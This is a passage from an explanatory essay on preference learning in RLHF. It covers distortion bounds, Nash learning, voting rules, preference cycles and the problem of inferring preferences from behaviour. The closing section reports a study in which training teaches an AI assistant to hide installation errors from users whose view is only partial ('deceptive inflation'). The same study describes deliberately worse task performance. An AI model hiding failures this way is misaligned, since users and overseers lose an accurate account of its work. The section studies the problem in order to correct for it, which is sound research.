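The curve of the logistic function causes this unavoidable loss. Suppose k is 5, and 19.9 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only four times as far from an even split, because they choose A almost every time. Every pair therefore splits 50–50 overall, and no method can identify A from the comparisons. A's average utility is 0.199, while every other answer's is 0.080, so with many answers, picking one at random loses about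 60 per cent of the possible utility. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

RLHF can lose more than this when annotators mostly compare answers that the policy will rarely give. Suppose 97 per cent of people get a utility of 0.2 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while 3 per cent get 1 from B and 0 from A or C. With k = 5, B beats C in 3.6 per cent of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2 per cent. If nearly every comparison involves C, the reward model scores B slightly higher than A, even though A would beat B in 71 per cent of direct comparisons. If the reference model almost never gives answer C and the limit on divergence keeps it rare, the choice is between A and B, and RLHF favours B, which has an average utility of 0.03, over A, which has 0.194.

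Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B. Gölz and colleagues prove its bound by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(k · (u(A) − u(B))) − 1/2 ≤ k · (u(A)/4 − ℓ · u(B)), where ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k

Let A be an answer from the Nash policy and B an answer from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. A quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the highest average utility. With k = 5, ℓ is 0.0987, so the highest average utility is at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

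The result also applies to Chatbot Arena's ratings, which pool votes from people with different needs. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model may be far less useful on average than another model on the list. They also worry that the ranking depends on which pairs the site shows, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It analyses a version that clips extreme rewards, and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the compared answers and those the reference model tends to give. If the compared answers come from the reference model, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible rate. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of answers that the reference model is likely to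 give.

Knowing which groups users belong to can also help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a policy that gives different groups different answers and matches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

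Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, which means the group lost about 7 per cent of the benefit of its best single policy. Under ordinary Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28 and the loss was about 22 per cent. These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than training a chatbot.

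### Treating the choices as votes

A developer can also defend pooling by treating the choices as votes and aiming to combine them by a rule that people can accept as fair, without claiming to measure benefit. A then wins in both the lukewarm and the divided population because 60 per cent chose it, and, as in an election, people who care more get no extra votes. This also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous to follow.

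The Borda count has some appeal as a voting rule because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers.

Anyone who defends pooling in this way has to defend the voting rule that the training actually applies. Many developers first reduce several annotators' judgements of a pair to a single majority label. In the example with three answers, A would then win both of its comparisons and come first, whereas B came first when the model used the individual choices. The labelling step replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, even though it looks like a way to remove noise.

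Real reward models also differ from the Borda count because they can't set each answer's score independently. If every annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the Borda count always ranks A higher, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a proof that a model which scores answers by a weighted sum of features can rank B higher.

A voting rule also justifies only the order of the answers to each prompt. In the ideal RLHF solution, answers with a higher Borda count gain more probability relative to the reference model, but the size of the gain depends on the gaps between the fitted scores. Those gaps also determine how training trades off one prompt against another, although the votes don't cover that tradeoff.

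## What if choices do not depend only on score differences?

Under the regret model, an unknown link function or hidden differences between people, each person still chooses according to a difference between two scores. People may not choose that way, and fitting software will return a score for every answer even if they don't, so we need to know what those scores mean.

### What the data encode before any model

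Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the choices instead of the scores. For two answers A and B to a prompt, divide A's wins over B by the number of times people compared them. With unlimited data this gives the probability that people prefer A to B, whatever caused their choices. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities exactly when we can give each answer a positive number h such that, for every compared pair,

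(A's wins over B) / (B's wins over A) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then the logarithm of h. Pukdee and colleagues show that a dataset always satisfies this condition if, for each prompt, the developer draws the preferred answer from one source and independently draws the rejected answer from another. Suppose the good source gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bad source gives them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of drawing A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A is preferred in 71 per cent of the pairs that contain both. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad source. This is 0.92 for A and 0 for B, and applying the logistic formula to the difference gives the same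 71 per cent. No annotator compared the answers, so the score of 0.92 reflects only how much more likely the good source is than the bad source to produce A.

If a developer makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

When no scores satisfy the condition, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this model minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. They checked this with simulated choices among 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not. The fitted scores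 approached the same target in both cases, so more data would not remove the remaining error.

### A three-way cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. If score differences explained the first two results, A would beat C 84 per cent of the time, but it wins only 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose people compare the three pairs equally often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average, as in the Borda result. Every answer wins 70 per cent of the time against one rival and 30 per cent against the other, which averages 50 per cent, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, and someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that people are indifferent between the answers, when their preferences actually form a cycle.

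The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If people compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. The model then ranks A first and predicts that it beats C 59 per cent of the time. If the extra comparisons are between B and C instead, B comes first, and if they are between C and A, C comes first. People's preferences are the same in all three datasets, so the developer's choice of pairs determines which option ranks first.

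Most preference datasets for language models cannot reveal a cycle because they compare only one pair of answers per prompt. A good fit on such data is therefore no evidence that the choices depend on scores.

### Separating scores from cycles

Where the graph contains loops, we can measure how much of the data scores can explain. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) split comparison data into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that scores cannot explain. One version of their method uses the log-odds of each choice, which would add up to zero around every loop if scores explained them. In the following example, the log-odds add up to 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.9.

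| Pair | Share of choices | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 81.8% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 71.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C over A | 18.2% | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.3 |

If we weight the pairs equally, the least-squares fit spreads the excess of 0.9 evenly around the loop and gives scores of 1.8, 0.6 and 0. The score part and the cyclic part are perpendicular, so their sums of squares, 5.04 and 0.27, add up to 5.31, the sum of squares for the log-odds. The cyclic part accounts for 5 per cent of the total here, compared with 100 per cent in the 70 per cent cycle.

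Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a certificate of reliability for the ranking. They separate inconsistencies within triangles from those that appear only around longer loops. For example, diners might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all might still prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency then lies in triangles, and the ranking is reliable for items far apart in it but not for neighbours.

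*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* estimates the loss from fitting scores to choices that have a cyclic part. When choices are close to even, the loss, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the 70 per cent cycle, this approximation gives 0.090 per comparison, and the exact loss is 0.082.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also applied the decomposition to Chatbot Arena votes. It dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the total, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. A share that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so no set of ratings reproduces these votes exactly. But the misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06 when the paper counted ties as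 half wins.

Cycles can arise from pooling people with different rankings or from one person weighing several criteria, so they need not mean that anyone is confused. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices, which may mix several orderings that are each consistent. The paper's statistical model is complex enough that it might not be identifiable, so the researchers first tested their fitting procedure on synthetic data.

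Cycles can appear between policies even when everyone ranks the outcomes the same way. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with nine outcomes, numbered from worst to best. One policy produces outcomes 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another produces 1, 6 and 8, and a third produces 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A leaderboard compares models in the same way, by sampling an answer from each.

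### Dropping scores altogether

A general preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer one to the other, without scoring either alone. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that represents each answer by several numbers and requires only that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. With two coordinates per answer, for instance, the log-odds of A over B could be

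a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

Place three answers evenly around a circle of radius 0.99, and each beats the next 70 per cent of the time.

Without scores there is no reward to maximise, so methods such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) aim for the Nash policy instead. In the 70 per cent cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any rival. A policy trained on the fitted scores may do worse. Suppose the reference model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. Because the fitted scores are equal, training would leave the model unchanged, yet a policy that always answers C would beat it 64 per cent of the time.

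An unrestricted preference model is more flexible but needs more data. For 100 answers to one prompt, it has 4,950 probabilities to learn, while a Bradley–Terry model has 99 score differences. Results for A against B and B against C no longer determine how A does against C, so the model must rely on direct comparisons or on whatever regularities its network imposes. It also doesn't give each answer the single score that best-of-N sampling and data filtering use.

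Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash policy is pessimistic because it is optimised against the worst-case opponent. They suggest repeatedly replacing the current answer with a new one, drawn from the reference model but weighted towards answers people prefer to the current one. If the pairwise preferences come from scores, this process and the regularised Nash policy both reduce to ordinary RLHF. If the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first step of each is approximately RLHF with the average preference for each answer as its reward, and the second step makes nearly all the correction for cycles. So dropping scores would probably change little on data like the Arena votes.

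### Nearly equal, or hard to tell apart?

A general preference model can predict what people choose, but people may not choose the better answer. For example, an answer with a subtle error might win half of its comparisons against a correct one because few annotators notice the error. Under Bradley–Terry, this even split implies that the two answers are equally good, and a general preference model trained on the same comparisons also learns to predict an even split.

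*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* represents this with

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward people would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention β, which cannot be negative, measures how far the difference in R reaches the choice. The default η covers influences unrelated to R, such as the order of the answers or their format. Both can vary from pair to pair. Suppose people choose A 60 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. All of these explanations fit:

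| Explanation | R(A) − R(B) | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but A appears first | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| B is much better, but A looks more polished | −2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The paper proves that this holds for whole datasets. For any rewards and any level of attention to each pair, some set of defaults reproduces every choice probability. If we rule out defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair still fit, so the data identify only the direction of each preference.

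Uneven attention can also make a Bradley–Terry fit rank outcomes wrongly even when the majority prefers the better outcome in every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The faults of B and C relative to A are hard to see, so A beats each of them only 60 per cent of the time. C's faults relative to B are obvious, so B beats C 88 per cent of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A.

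When attention is low, it also takes more labels to find the better answer. In the simplest case, with no defaults and small differences, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

Setting every η to zero and every β to 1 is an assumption about people that can be false, unlike setting the average score to zero, which no choice could contradict. We can test part of this assumption by showing the answers in both orders. If A wins 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, is free of the order effect if order shifts the log-odds by the same amount each way. Swapping the order doesn't reveal a liking for confident prose, because the prose moves with the answer. Such a liking can also add a fixed bonus to each answer, exactly as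 a score would, so the absence of cycles doesn't rule it out.

A developer can measure β and η with test pairs whose true difference is known. If pairs of equal quality have log-odds of 0.3 and pairs with a difference of 2 have log-odds of 1.3, then η is 0.3 and β is 0.5. A new pair with log-odds of 0.8 then has a true difference of 1, if people judge it as they judged the test pairs. The developer can also give annotators more time. If the log-odds for A rise from 0.4 to 2, and the extra time raised attention without changing the default, A must be better.

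Measurements other than the choice can also help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gaps, so the choices revealed each person's β. The highest β was six times the lowest. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. A single response time contained a little information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself contained almost none. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot answers.

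### Can behaviour show what people want?

Without the requirement that β is not negative, we could reverse every reward and explain the same choices by saying that people consistently pick what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem affects any attempt to infer wants from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, since a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the reward.

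Suppose someone always takes cake over salad. They may want cake and choose well, want salad and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit. Watching them in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. The ambiguity matters because a system that wrongly concludes the person wants salad will bring salad. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the additive constant and the positive scale factor, which they consider unproblematic because neither changes which behaviour is best.

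Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. A program for the person's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to produce a planner that ignores its reward, or a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. A sensible account must record every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones.

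That step is open to challenge. A sensible account may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. If human actions arise from wants and biases, a program that computes those actions may need to represent both. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer, because they add instructions to that program. Similarly, in physics we could replace the laws of nature with one law that lists everything that happens, but physicists still rely on simplicity to reject that law.

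The original and reversed rewards can also have very different prior probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so if reversing everything adds ten bits, the reversed theory starts about a thousand times less probable. The theorem limits the difference in length but doesn't determine which version is shorter, which can depend on the programming language.

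The argument holds up best in what it says about telling preferences from mistakes. A taste for good chocolate and the influence of an irrelevant number both help predict what a person buys. Even a program that predicts the person's behaviour perfectly need not label the first as a want to satisfy and the second as a mistake to correct. People make such distinctions about each other all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. Bradley–Terry includes a strong one, that people choose the better option more often than not.

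### When people see only part of what happened

Even careful annotators with sensible preferences can mislead a learner if they cannot see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a log that doesn't mention the software could mean either that the assistant never tried to install it or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. Users judge the log by the average value of what they believe may have happened, but standard RLHF treats their choices as judgements of what did happen.

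Suppose an installation works half the time. To the user, success is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −7 because it is harder to repair. The table compares a trusting user, who believes a silent log means a hidden failure 10 per cent of the time, with a suspicious user, who believes this 90 per cent of the time.

| What the assistant does | True average value | As the trusting user sees it | As the suspicious user sees it |
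|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |

Training on the trusting user's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors, although this is the worst of the three policies. With these numbers, hiding errors stops being an advantage only when the user's suspicion exceeds 71 per cent. The assistant need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever looks best in the log.

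Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They pair it with overjustification, in which a system performs worse at its task to avoid being underrated. For example, a doctoral student might spend a supervision meeting proving that last week's work got done. If what the user sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these must occur. The worse policy looks better despite its lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger than the best policy's. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if overestimates are higher or underestimates are lower.

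A learner that knows what users believe can correct for it, but some ambiguity may remain. Suppose a log reports success, and the user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the assistant left error messages on and a 10 per cent chance that it had switched them off. The user's choices reveal only the average:

0.9 × (value with errors on) + 0.1 × (value with errors off) = 6

The values could be 6 and 6, or 7 and −3, or 0 and 60. Any pair with this average produces the same choices, but if the values are 0 and 60, the best assistant always switches error messages off. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, choices stay the same if we add to the returns a constant and any amounts that average zero under every belief the user might form, as long as the new returns still come from rewards for individual states. Unlike potential shaping, adding amounts that average zero in this way can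 change the best policy.

Requiring returns to come from state rewards sometimes removes the ambiguity completely, as in an example where the assistant chooses between brief and detailed logs. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the user's beliefs found it in three. The theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain in one of those three, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

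Developers don't know what each annotator believes about the parts of a task they cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns if no ambiguity remains. They also suggest ways to rely less on knowing the beliefs, such as combining many cheap judgements of partial logs with a few expensive judgements of everything the system did, or letting people question the system about what the log leaves out. Questioning works only if the system's answers are true, which annotators who see only the log cannot check.
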